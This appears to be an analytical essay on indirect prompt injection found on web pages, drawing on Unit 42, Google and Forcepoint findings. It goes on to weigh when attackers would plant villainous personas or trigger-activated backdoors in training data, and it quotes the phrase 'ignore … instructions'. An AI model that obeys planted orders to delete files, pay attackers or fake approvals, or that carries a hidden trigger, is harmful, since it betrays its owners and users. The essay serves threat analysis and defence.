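Attackers who plant instructions in someone else's agent have to write down what they want, so the instructions are unusually direct evidence of their aims. These attackers can also ask for a villainous character about as easily as they can give an order, an option that criminals who use commercial models may not have had.

*Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, sorts the instructions the team found planted on web pages. The last column of this table is inferred.

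| What the instruction asks for | Share | Who might want it |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant output | 28.6% | Pranksters, and people who don't want AI reading their pages |
| Destruction of data | 14.2% | Saboteurs |
| Approval from an AI moderator | 9.5% | Fraudsters |
| No access for AI | 8.1% | Website owners |
| A better search ranking | 8.1% | Fraudsters and sellers |
| An unauthorised payment | 6.2% | Thieves |
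| Other | 24.8% | Various |

One page contained instructions for agents to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Another contained instructions to send $5,000 to the attacker, and a third contained instructions to write a glowing review of a spa in Costa Rica.

Instructions to produce irrelevant output or destroy data make up 42.8% of the total, compared with 23.8% for the three categories aimed mostly at making money. This gap may overstate the interest in sabotage relative to theft, because Unit 42 classes irrelevant output as playful, protective or otherwise not malicious. Some of the destructive instructions may be protective too. One page included instructions for agents to delete data and to stop scraping the site (copying its content in bulk). Its author seems to have been angry with bots in general, with no particular victim in mind.

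These percentages need some caution because Unit 42 does not give the number of instructions it counted, and it judges severity by what the attacker wanted, not by what happened. For example, it reports a scam advertiser's attempt to fool an AI reviewer but knows of no confirmed case of such an attempt working.

Google published a similar search in April 2026. It used Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots that each cover two to three billion web pages. The researchers searched for phrases common in known attacks, used Google's Gemini model to classify the purpose of each match, and checked the results by hand. In early trials, most of the matches were harmless, such as articles explaining the technique.

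The real attempts included pranks, notes to help AI summarise a page properly, and efforts to make assistants recommend one business over others. Some website owners wanted to keep agents away, and one tried to send them to a page that never finished loading. A few instructions were meant to steal data, and others told agents to delete every file on the user's computer. Google thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to succeed and found that most of the people responsible seemed to be individuals running experiments or playing pranks.

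Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google does not say how many cases there were, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands. The security company Forcepoint found more signs of organisation, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Several sites shared the same templates, and one instruction contained all the details of a PayPal payment. But neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

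Both Unit 42 and Google looked at web pages, which probably makes pranksters and vandals seem more common than they are. Instructions on an open web page can reach any agent that visits. This suits someone who doesn't care whose files are deleted, but a thief who wants one company's customer records has little reason to target every visitor. Google's archive also leaves out most social media.

The mix of attackers' goals may change as agents improve. Google notes that attackers consider whether an attack is worthwhile, and that hijacked systems used to be unreliable at carrying out malicious actions. Unreliability deters thieves more than vandals, because a thief needs the payment to reach the right account, while a vandal only needs the agent to produce nonsense. If agents become more reliable and control more money, thieves will have more to gain from hijacking them.

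### How many ask for a character?

Hardly any of the known instructions ask for a character, and the published examples include no villains. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* describes the closest example from Google's search, a prank that gave assistants a character with no harmful aims by telling them to behave like a baby bird and tweet.

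Unit 42 describes twelve cases in detail, and in each one the attacker asks for a particular result. Attackers do use personas, but they still decide what the agent should do. The persona is only meant to get past the model's safeguards, much as some users ask for a villain because it is less likely to refuse them.

These counts could have missed a few requests for villains, which might be among Unit 42's "other" instructions or in places that neither search covered. Google's search started from familiar phrases such as "ignore … instructions", so it may have been better at finding orders than descriptions of a personality. But if many attackers wanted villains, at least one request for a villain would probably have appeared in the published examples.

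The likely explanation is that an order works better than a misaligned character, even for most saboteurs. An agent may spend only a few seconds on a page. It can carry out an order to delete files in that time, but a character that resents its owner might not do any damage. Such characters are also erratic, so a saboteur with only one chance would not want to depend on one.

An attacker's order can also affect later tasks. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, a planted memory led to the behaviour the attacker wanted in up to 66% of agent tasks related to the attacker's goal, counting failures at every stage. The attacker was absent throughout, and the assistant needed no aims of its own to keep following the order.

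Hijacking also depends on obedience. The small company's agent goes wrong because it follows instructions too readily, including a stranger's. If it already had strong aims of its own, it might ignore both the stranger and its owner. The best target for an attacker who wants to give orders is therefore a compliant tool that can't tell who its operator is.

### When would a saboteur prefer a villain?

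A saboteur who doesn't know what the agent can do could use either a villainous character or a general order to do damage. Both leave the agent free to find some way to cause harm, while a specific order, such as one to delete a database, achieves nothing if the agent has no database. The villain has a clearer advantage when the saboteur wants to disgrace the agent's owner and make the agent's behavior look like the owner's fault.

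The small company might also use its agent to answer customers. If the agent sends every customer the same insult, people will assume that somebody hacked it, and some may sympathise with the company. But if it belittles one customer, gives another dangerous advice and encourages a third to break the law, it will look badly made, and customers will blame the company for releasing it. The inconsistency that made a misaligned character useless to the extortionist would help the saboteur, because no single order would seem to explain what the agent did.

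Microsoft had to apologise for Tay even though it blamed a coordinated attack, so a company can be disgraced even when outsiders cause the trouble. It can also be hard to establish who is responsible. Scott Shambaugh could not be sure whether anybody had ordered the attack on him.

However, an agent can disgrace its owner only if other people see what it does. One that only pays bills can embarrass its owner in front of a few suppliers at most. The owner can also switch the agent off, as Microsoft did with Tay, and then restore its original settings. A planted villain therefore suits an attacker who needs to cause serious embarrassment for only a day, such as someone who wants to spoil a product launch, but it would be a poor choice for anyone who wants to weaken a company over months.

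### Who would want a company's model to be misaligned?

Some saboteurs might try to tamper with a model while its developer is training it. A hijacked agent harms one owner and the people it deals with, but a model that became misaligned in training could affect everyone who uses it. Rival companies, hostile states and people who oppose AI could each have a motive to do this, though that isn't evidence that any of them has tried.

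A rival might hope to win a developer's customers by making the developer's model notorious. But it would be safer to make the model slightly worse than the rival's own, which would cause no scandal and prompt no investigation. A scandal could also hurt the rival, because customers might lose trust in every company's models and governments might regulate them all more strictly. If the rival used public text to tamper with the model, its own model might learn from that text too.

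A state might want a foreign model to fail in the ministries and armed forces that rely on it. The main difficulty would be timing, because a model that misbehaved at random would do so in peacetime, and the developer would fix it long before any conflict. Misalignment that stayed hidden until a particular trigger appeared would suit the state better, and *Emergent Misalignment* showed that this is possible. Such a model would combine the obedient tool with the misaligned character, since the state would choose when the harm began but leave its form to the character.

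A state that wants to steal secrets has the same reasons as any other thief to avoid planting a misaligned character. The state may also rely on the model it would be sabotaging. Anthropic caught Russian and Chinese espionage groups using Claude, and a misaligned Claude could have ruined their operations as well as other users' work.

An opponent of AI might want a famous model to turn vicious in public, because this would seem to prove that the technology is dangerous. But once somebody discovered the tampering, the developer could present itself as the victim, and the opponent's cause would lose credibility. Making a widely used model dangerous would also endanger the people the opponent wants to protect.

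### Is the embarrassment worth the risk of being noticed?

People can catch a saboteur by noticing the misbehaviour, the tampering or both. Attackers differ in which of these discoveries they can accept. The table is inferred from their aims.

| Attacker | Does the attacker want people to see the misbehaviour? | What happens if they discover the tampering? | What suits the attacker best |
|---|---|---|---|
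| Thief | No | The thief loses access | A loyal agent with false information |
| Vandal who wants data destroyed | Only afterwards | Little, if nobody can identify the vandal | One destructive order |
| Rival company | Yes | The rival may face lawsuits and lose its own customers | An erratic villain that looks like a mistake |
| State preparing for conflict | Only at a time it chooses | The developer repairs the model | A villain that waits for a signal |
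| Opponent of AI | Yes | The warning loses its force | An erratic villain that looks like a mistake |

A misaligned character gives an attacker better deniability than most kinds of sabotage. If a model sends documents to a particular address, investigators can ask who owns the address, but a model that is unpleasant to everybody benefits no one in particular. Developers can also create such a character by accident, so investigators might suspect the company's own training before looking for an intruder.

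But a villain obvious enough to embarrass a company is also easier to find before release. A developer that asked it a few dozen innocent questions might notice the problem, and could probably fix most of it with a little more training. The saboteur would then have wasted some of the company's time without embarrassing it. The toxic persona feature that OpenAI found might let the developer detect the problem even earlier.

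Hidden sabotage would be harder to catch. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that tampered examples may barely affect a model trained on them alone, but teach it to misbehave in response to a trigger when the developer adds similar, untampered examples. A developer who checked each set of data separately could therefore miss the problem. But a saboteur who couldn't see the rest of the data would struggle to predict what the finished model would do.

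The balance depends heavily on what the saboteur stands to lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that disgracing a developer is worth 100, and that there is a 10% chance of the character surviving the developer's tests and causing a scandal. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance of investigators identifying the saboteur. For a rival company that could lose 1,000 in damages and customers, the expected payoff is

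0.1 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40

For a state that would lose only 100 if investigators identified it, the payoff is

0.1 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 5

A state can deny an accusation and carry on, as North Korea did after the Binance theft. A company that sells AI to the public would find that much harder, because its customers, its employees and the courts could all act on the accusation. States are therefore the most likely of the three to find this kind of sabotage worthwhile, unless an opponent of AI wants the scandal so much that no personal loss would deter them.
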